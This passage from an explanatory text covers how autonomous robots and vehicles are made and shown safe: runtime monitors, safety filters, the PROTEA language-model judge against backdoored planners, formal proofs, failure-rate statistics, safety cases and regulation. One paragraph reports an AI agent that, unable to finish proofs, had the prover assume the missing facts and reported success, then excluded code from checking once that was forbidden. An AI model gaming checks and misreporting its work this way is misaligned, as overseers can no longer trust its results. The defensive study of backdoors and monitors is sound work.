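4. The backup brings the machine into a safe state, for instance by braking in a straight line. Once there is enough room again, the rule can return control to the complex controller.

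This design works even if nobody understands the neural network, because engineers need to trust only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. These parts can be small enough to examine line by line.

For a robot that brakes in front of obstacles, the monitor's central calculation is the stopping distance. Suppose the robot moves at $v = 2$ m/s, its brakes slow it by $a = 2$ m/s², and $t = 0.5$ seconds pass between a measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. The robot needs

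$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2 \times 0.5 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1 + 1 = 2\ \text{m}.$$

The monitor must therefore act before an obstacle is within 2 metres. If it checks every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 20 cm between checks, so the limit should be 2.2 metres. The rule for returning control needs a larger distance, perhaps 3 metres, or control would keep switching back and forth at the limit.

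The distance the robot needs depends heavily on the assumptions. On a wet floor that halves the braking, it needs 3 metres to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, they cover 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to stop, so the monitor has to act when they are 4.25 metres apart. A safety margin wide enough for all such cases slows the robot down. Even on a dry floor, it could drive at only about 1.65 m/s with an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead. In a crowded aisle, it might spend much of the day moving slowly or standing still.

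The arrangement fails if distance readings are too long. Suppose a false signal adds one metre to every reading. The monitor triggers the brakes when the reading falls to 2 metres, but the shelf is then only 1 metre away. The robot covers that metre during the half-second delay and hits the shelf at its full speed of 2 m/s, even though the monitor, the rule and the backup have all worked as designed. Readings that are too short make the robot brake unnecessarily, which is safer but would let an attacker stop work. Giving the monitor its own independent sensor, and checking that sensor against the controller's, makes such attacks harder.

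The HACMS helicopter carried a monitor of this kind, a geofence that overrides other commands when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The developers proved the geofence software correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. In the final demonstration, malware could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker had installed it or it had arrived on a camera. But the geofence needs an accurate position, so a counterfeit satellite signal that shifted the calculated position by a kilometre could let an aircraft cross the boundary unless another instrument revealed the error.

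A *safety filter* works similarly but changes a command instead of switching to a backup. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, describe the usual calculation. If $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the command that the main controller proposes, the filter looks for the command $u$ that minimises

$$\lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

among all those that satisfy the safety rules. In other words, it picks the closest permitted command. If the controller asks the robot's arm to move through a person's shoulder, the filter might bend the path around it. The same research, from October 2026, found gaps in the safety filters of humanoid robots, which can leave a robot unable to avoid a collision.

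### Do limits defeat the purpose of autonomy?

In 2015, Atkinson objected to "ill-informed" attempts to constrain an autonomous machine from outside. He argued that these constraints sacrifice the technology's most important strength, its ability "to perform in ways we cannot a priori anticipate". Engineers would have little need for an autonomous rescue robot if they could list in advance everything it should do.

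Runtime assurance can limit harm by restricting where a machine may end up, without dictating how it does its work. A warehouse robot can take a route no engineer thought of, as long as it can still stop in time. Many safety filters leave commands unchanged while the robot is far enough from any obstacle. Some also limit how fast it may approach the boundary of the safe region, so they intervene a little earlier.

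The reply is convincing for speeds and distances, where an engineer can write down which states are unsafe. It is weaker when the margin has to be so wide that the robot can barely work, and it doesn't help when nobody can define the harm in measurable terms, as with a misleading email. Atkinson's objection is stronger against CaMeL, which does fix the possible actions in advance and so can't complete some tasks. But he acknowledged in the same paper that nobody could guarantee that a sufficiently autonomous machine would obey its stated policies, which is a good reason to put at least some limits outside the machine.

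### Checking a plan before the robot acts

A household robot could pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to the table and later serve coffee in it. A monitor that measures distances would not detect a problem, because the robot hits nothing. Each step could also belong to an innocent task. To defend against such plans, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the research group that built the MuTRAP backdoor, uses a separate language model to judge each action.

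PROTEA first cuts the description of the home down to what the plan involves, so that the judge has less to read. It then goes through the plan one action at a time. The judge receives the next action, the actions before it and the current state of the objects, and classifies the action as malicious or not. If the action passes, another call to a language model updates the stored description, for example to record that a cup now contains bleach. The judge then has this information if the plan later calls for coffee in that cup. If the judge classifies an action as malicious, the robot stops and can make a new plan.

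To test this, the researchers took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator and made harmful versions by inserting actions from a list of 91 harmful behaviours, such as switching on a microwave with a fork inside or throwing away a phone. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They measured *recall*, the share of harmful plans the judge caught, and *precision*, the share of flagged plans that were harmful. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

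| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised more false alarms, because ordinary actions looked suspicious when judged one at a time. The judges flagged a robot for walking towards a rubbish bin, or for throwing out clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. PROTEA did help three other models, which had missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when given each plan whole. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. Developers have since released much stronger models than these six, and they might not need the extra steps.

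Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called the defence "reasonably accurate" in October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*). That is a fair description of the test results, but precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be much lower in a home where harmful plans are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 plans are harmful, it will catch nine or ten of them but also stop about 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

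PROTEA also takes time, because it needs up to two model calls for every action. A plan with 20 actions could need 40 calls, compared with one for the simpler method.

PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the description of the home is correct. If someone has poured bleach into a water bottle, the judge may approve a plan to serve it. The check may also be worthless if an attacker has corrupted the judge as well as the planner. PROTEA examines planned actions, not the movements that carry them out, so a robot could still drop a knife while following a harmless plan. A runtime monitor might catch some of those errors, which is a reason to use one alongside PROTEA.

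### When stopping is safe

Designers must also decide what the machine should do after a safeguard finds a problem. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a fault puts it into a harmless state, and *fail-operational* if it can continue its essential work despite the fault.

A warehouse robot that fails can usually just stop, but stopping in the wrong place creates a new danger. A stopped robot can block a fire exit, and robotaxis that waited in San Francisco's traffic lanes held up an ambulance. A safer backup system would first move the robot to the side of the aisle. This requires steering and some reliable knowledge of the surroundings, so the system has to be more complex than a brake.

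A drone in the air cannot make itself safe by stopping its motors. From a height of 50 metres, it would hit the ground about 3.2 seconds later at roughly 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Its backup has to be able to fly and land, which makes it harder to verify than one that only stops the machine. The monitor must also account for battery charge. If the nearest safe landing place is 3 km away and the drone flies at 10 m/s, the backup must take over while the battery still holds enough charge for five minutes of flight, plus a reserve for wind.

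Designers have to decide beforehand which functions must survive a failure. The HACMS quadcopter kept flying after testers destroyed its camera application because nothing essential to flight depended on that application. If the quadcopter had navigated by camera alone, isolating the application would have kept the damage from spreading, but the aircraft would still have been unable to navigate.

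Choosing whether to halt or carry on is harder after an attack than after an accidental fault. After an accidental fault, the machine can carry on with whatever still works, but after an intrusion nobody may know which parts are sound, and carrying on could mean following the intruder's orders. Halting, however, may be what the attacker wanted. Atkinson left open what "fail safe" and "fail operational" should mean for an autonomous machine that someone may have subverted. Isolation gives a partial answer, since the machine can reasonably keep using parts the intruder could not have reached.

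Stopping can also cause problems for software agents. An agent that halts after paying a supplier but before recording the order leaves the accounts wrong, and the next agent may pay again. Databases have long avoided this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but this can't reverse a payment that has already left the bank.

### Human override

A person with a stop button is the oldest safeguard and can catch failures that no designer wrote a rule for, but is often too slow. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice that a robot moving at 2 m/s is about to hit something and press the button, the robot travels 4 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs another 2 metres to stop, for a total of 6 metres, three times the distance needed with the automatic monitor.

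Human attention is also limited. The safety pilot in the HACMS helicopter watched one aircraft, but a warehouse supervisor may have to watch two hundred robots. Automatic requests for help don't solve this if they all arrive at once, as Waymo's did during the power cut. If the supervisor also has to review 500 false alarms for every 10 real ones, they will probably start approving plans without reading them.

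An intruder may also be able to block the override, as one flaw in the Vision 60 robot allowed. A switch on the robot's body that physically cuts power to the motors avoids that problem, if someone is close enough to reach it and the robot is not carrying a load that would fall. People can do more when they have time to think, such as when approving a large payment or deciding whether a stopped robot may start again.

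## How can a machine be shown to be safe and secure?

Before a company lets a robot with an automatic brake work among people, it needs evidence that the brake will work. The company can prove properties of the software, run the robot for a long time and count the failures, simulate rare situations, or pay people to attack the robot. These methods support different claims, so a result from one can't simply replace a result from another.

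### Specification, model and proof

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification. Take a delivery robot that must never move while its cargo door is open. The specification states this rule in a form that a program can check:

$$\Box\,(\text{door open} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{moving})$$

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", and $\neg$ means "not".

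In the model, the door is open or closed and the robot is moving or still, which makes four possible states. The robot starts out still, with the door closed. Its controller starts the motors only if the door is closed, and if the door opens, it stops them in its next cycle.

A model checker is a program that follows every possible sequence of events from the starting state. Here it finds a violation in two steps, when the robot sets off and somebody then opens the door. The robot keeps moving with the door open until the controller's next cycle. A tester could easily miss this because it lasts a fraction of a second. If the engineers add a lock that holds the door shut while the robot moves, and include it in the model, the checker can reach only three of the four states. None of the three breaks the rule, which completes the proof.

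The proof covers only the modelled world. A real lock can break, and a worn sensor can report an open door as closed. If an engineer added a broken lock to the model, the checker would find the violation again, but someone has to think of that failure first. Adding detail also makes the search longer, because each yes-or-no detail doubles the number of possible states.

### Checking the software that decides

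An accurate model of everything around a robot would be enormous and rely on many guesses. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) therefore proposed checking only the decision-making software. They write this software as explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which a model checker can follow step by step. The checker doesn't need a detailed model of the surroundings because it gives the program every possible combination of sensor reports. For example, ten yes-or-no reports have 1,024 combinations.

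This approach proves a weaker property. An engineer would like to show that nothing bad ever happens, $\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$. Dennis and colleagues instead show

$$\Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad},$$

where $B$ means "the program believes". Applied to the delivery robot, the proof would establish that the program never chooses to move while it has the door recorded as open. With a faulty door sensor, the robot could drive off with its door open and the theorem would still be true.

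Dennis and colleagues accept this limit. In many of the machines they consider, a program replaces a human pilot who operated a trusted control system, so the main concern is whether the program makes the decisions a person would make with the same information. They leave the physical effects of those decisions to a separate analysis.

Checking a model of a program leaves the risk that the real program differs from the model. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes Agent Java PathFinder, a checker that avoids this risk by examining the same code the robot will run. The check runs before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

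*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) used this checker on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a small separate program must stop it whenever an obstacle comes within 5 cm. This is a form of runtime assurance in which the trusted component is backed by a proof. The researchers proved that the program follows the stopping rule, verified its connection to the rest of the robot with a second tool, and then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

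Their proof doesn't cover the processing of the laser scanner's readings or the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. It also doesn't show that the robot will stop within those 5 cm. If its brakes took hold instantly and slowed it by 2 m/s², it could stop in that distance only from speeds up to $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.45$ m/s. The real brakes have to be measured to know whether the robot can stop in time.

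Model checking is the dominant formal method for autonomous robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024, of which 130 used model checking. Only 31 applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component, such as a neural network, although the number has been rising since 2018.

### Proofs about neural networks

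A neural network has no list of beliefs to check, but it consists of arithmetic, so a program can calculate limits on its output. Consider a tiny network that sets a robot's speed $v$, in metres per second, from the distance $x$ to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

$$v = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-1).$$

Each $\max$ is one artificial neuron, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 2 and the speed must never exceed 1.5.

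The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that the difference is at most 2. The proof fails, even though the network's output never exceeds 1. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at most 1, the second neuron gives zero, so $v = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is at least 1, both neurons pass on their input, so $v = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The two cases cover every distance in the range, so they prove the limit even for distances that nobody has tested.

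Each neuron that has to be split can double the number of cases to check. If 30 neurons could each be in either condition, there are up to $2^{30}$ cases, more than a billion. The best tools therefore calculate tighter limits first and split only where they have to.

For a network that labels images, a typical specification requires the label to stay the same if no colour value in a given image changes by more than a small amount, which may be a single step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A proof that the network meets this specification covers every such variation of that image, which no amount of testing could do. It doesn't cover a different image or a larger change, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Nobody knows how to write a specification for "every image that shows a pedestrian".

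Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, accounted for only 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. It was also the largest network in the previous year's contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The biggest robot planners in the MuTRAP backdoor study had about 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as this classifier.

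The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the contest. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

Even with small networks, making a network easier to prove correct often makes it less accurate. In one set of tasks, a network trained to make proofs easier labelled 83.5% of small test pictures correctly, but the winning tool could prove that the label would stay correct under changes of up to two steps per colour value for only 66.0% of the pictures. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, was right on 57.2% of the pictures and provably right on 35.5%. In 2018, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy doubted that formal analysis could keep up with complex AI. Their doubt still looks reasonable for large networks, but not for small ones with a narrow task.

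The tools can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. The organizers eventually want every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

### Have AI-written proofs changed the cost?

seL4's developers needed about 11 person-years to prove a kernel of some 10,000 lines correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a comparable result for xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. They designed the overall plan and the main intermediate steps, and AI agents wrote the proofs, which run to about 1.6 million lines. Nobody had to read them, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker verified every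 step. If both researchers had worked on xv6 every single day, that would still be only 204 person-days.

The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof goes down to individual steps of the processor and covers several processor cores running at once. Unlike the seL4 proof, it does not show that one program can't learn another's secrets. It also doesn't guarantee that the system produces any output. For example, one of its theorems states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of permitted errors. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers also ran the system to check that it worked.

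The project exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical description of the processor. Errors in the description are a risk in every proof of this kind, because a theorem about a faulty description may not hold for the real chip.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. For one encryption method, supervising the agent took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for comparable work. Philipp estimates that using the agent reduced human time by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, but calls this single comparison illustrative only.

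Some defects passed every proof. In one program for secure connections, the agent swapped two items in the procedure for making encryption keys. The proof showed only that the program never crashed or read memory it shouldn't, so the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent one. Another agent could not complete some proofs, so it told the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. Philipp's review caught this. After a written rule prohibited it, the agent excluded parts of the code from checking instead.

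AI can now also build the verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 contest, scoring within 3% of the winner with no recorded wrong answers.

Writing proofs has therefore become much easier, at least for small systems with expert supervision, but deciding what to prove has not. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that an AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4, but people had already worked out what those theorems should state. Similarly, a person would have had to specify the right order for the agent that swapped the key ingredients.

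### How far must a car drive without failing?

Nobody can write a complete specification for driving in a city, so developers also rely on counting failures. Suppose a car has a failure rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and the failures are independent. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

To have 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, testers need a distance so long that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives

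$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For one failure per 100 million miles, $\lambda$ is $10^{-8}$ and the car must drive about 300 million miles without failing. If it fails once along the way, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, argues that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a driverless car is at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

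Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count of $x$ failures is about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{x}$. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%, testers would need to record $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and a safer car would have to drive even farther to reach the same count.

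Frequent failures are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so an autonomous car could be shown to match that rate with under 4 million injury-free miles. Two hundred warehouse robots that each make 100 trips a day would need 150 days without a failure to show a failure rate below one per million trips.

### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault:

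| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |

The first row implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

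Waymo chose the method and published the results itself, but its crash data come from reports that US law requires, so outsiders can check much of the work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier comparison at 56.7 million miles, appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The human data are weaker than Waymo's because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo adjusts the human figures for this when comparing crashes with any injury, but not when comparing those with serious injuries, so its advantage in serious-injury crashes is probably larger than it looks. The human figures also exclude freeways.

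It is not yet clear from the record whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A car no safer than that would have about a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death. Crash statistics also leave out some kinds of harm. A robotaxi that blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut would not appear in them unless it was also in a crash.

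Companies that run driverless cars have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a report from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

### Attackers and software updates

The calculation of failure-free distance assumes that dangerous situations arise by chance, but an attacker can choose them. Suppose a car always misreads a particular pattern on a road sign, and this pattern occurs naturally once in 10 billion miles. A test of 300 million miles has a 97% chance of never encountering it. The test would correctly show that the car rarely fails in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who found the pattern could print it and put it up at every junction in a city.

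A failure rate is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. An attacker changes those frequencies, so even over many more miles of testing, a low failure rate would be evidence of safety in ordinary use but little evidence of security.

A software update causes a different problem, because the recorded miles were driven by the old version. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month, each version can show only that its failure rate is below 30 per 100 million miles. Discarding all the earlier evidence would be too strict when an update changes only the passenger screen. But retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so the developer needs a reason to believe the new network is at least as safe as the old one. Repeating earlier tests helps, but only with failures that somebody already thought to test for.

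### Simulation

In a simulator, engineers can make a pedestrian step into the road 30,000 times in an afternoon. This can save an enormous amount of driving. Suppose that pedestrians step out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. If the car passes 30,000 independent simulated cases without a collision, its failure rate in that situation is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The rate of such collisions per mile is then below

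$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10^{-9},$$

or one in a billion miles. Showing the same thing on the road would take about 3 billion miles.

The result assumes that the engineers know how often pedestrians step out and that the simulated pedestrians vary as real ones do. The simulator can't test either assumption. If every simulated person wears clothes that the cameras detect easily, the 30,000 cases provide much less evidence than 30,000 varied ones would. The calculation covers only this situation, so other kinds of collision need their own tests.

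Engineers compare a sample of simulated runs with real ones. Benjumea and colleagues ran their inspection robot in a simulated storage room for nuclear waste and then in a laboratory. If a real robot brakes later than the simulated one, engineers can correct the simulator. The comparison works well for brakes and friction, which they can measure. It is much harder to check whether a simulated crowd behaves like a real crowd in an emergency.

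### Adversarial testing

The most direct evidence about a machine's security comes from testers who look for the worst case, as an attacker would. They prove that the machine has a weakness if they get in. How much their failure shows depends on what they had to work with. DARPA's testers started with a foothold inside the quadcopter's computer, so their failure was much stronger evidence of security than the failure of someone with no access would have been.

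A useful report of such a test states what access the testers had, how long they worked, what they counted as success and whether they could adapt to the defences. Adaptation matters because a better-trained attacker can succeed far more often against the same model, as Gray Swan found with Claude Opus 5.

Testers can rarely convert such a result into a probability of attack on a real machine, because criminals differ from paid testers in skill, patience and motive, and their tools improve. Repeated tests can still show whether defences are getting better. If the same team needed two days to take over last year's robot and fails to take over this year's in two months, the new robot is harder for that team to attack. Like the failure-free miles, the finding becomes less reliable with every update, but it can also become outdated without any change to the robot if someone discovers a new method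 of attack.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this robot will not injure anyone in this warehouse", and divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
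| The software brakes whenever a reading is below the limit | Formal proof | Whether the readings are right |
| The robot stops within 2 metres | Brake tests on the real floor, dry and wet | Worn brakes, spilled oil |
| The sensors detect people in time | Recorded trials and simulation | Unusual clothing or postures |
| An outsider can't switch off the brake | Adversarial test with full access to the software | Methods discovered later |
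| Failures are rare in ordinary use | Months of supervised operation | Situations that did not occur |

Claims in one row address some of the gaps in another. For example, the proof about braking assumes correct readings, and the sensor trials provide evidence for that assumption. The argument also records what each piece of evidence depends on. If the warehouse gets a new floor, the owner can see that the brake tests no longer apply but the proof still does. After a software update, the proof may need repeating while the brake tests remain valid.

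A safety case does not make weak evidence strong. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Claims may also fail together, for example if the same supplier made both the sensors and the equipment used to test them. The top claim may also leave out a danger that nobody considered.

The people who write a safety case usually want the machine approved, so they may look only for evidence that supports approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the hazard and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A safety case is more convincing if independent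 reviewers have tried to refute it.

Waymo uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. That order is sensible, since the statistics only exist once the cars have driven among the public.

### What the rules demand

No single law covers every autonomous machine. Four sets of rules show how much the demands differ:

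| Rule | Who must show it | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | The machine meets safety requirements, and tampering can't make it dangerous | National authorities on request; for some learning systems, an independent body before sale |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | The product is secure enough for its risks, and the maker will fix flaws | National authorities on request; for some riskier products, an independent body before sale |
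| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturer | The company manages cyber risks, and the vehicle type is protected against them | A national approval authority, before sale |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The military organizations developing the weapon | The weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and leaves room for human judgement over force | Senior defence officials, before development and again before use |

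The Machinery Regulation replaces an EU directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, manufacturers assess their own products and keep the technical file ready for inspectors. They need an independent assessment if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. It is unclear whether that wording covers a network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. If an owner makes a change the manufacturer didn't plan for, including a software change, and it creates a new hazard that calls for further protection, the regulation treats the machine as a new product and the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties.

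The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including robot vacuums. Its main requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, are that manufacturers assess their products' cyber risks, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send a first warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These reports could in time give a better picture of attacks on robots than today's nearly empty public record.

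The Act excludes cars already covered by vehicle rules. For these, the EU applies UN Regulation 155, which has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cyber risks. It must then show for each vehicle type that it has identified the important risks, dealt with them and tested the protections. After the sale, it must monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The United States does not apply this regulation, so Waymo's cars there don't need this approval.

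Directive 3000.09 is an internal rule of the US Department of Defense, and outsiders can't enforce it. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot. Testers must show that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which ordinary failure statistics can't establish. After a software change, they must retest the critical safety features. Some weapons are exempt from review by senior officials, such as certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

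International rules for such weapons are much less developed. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. A large majority of the UN General Assembly has backed the effort in yearly votes, but the United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution.

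No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force, and a new one would bind only the states that joined it. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to examine whether a new weapon would break international law. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to show the result to anyone.
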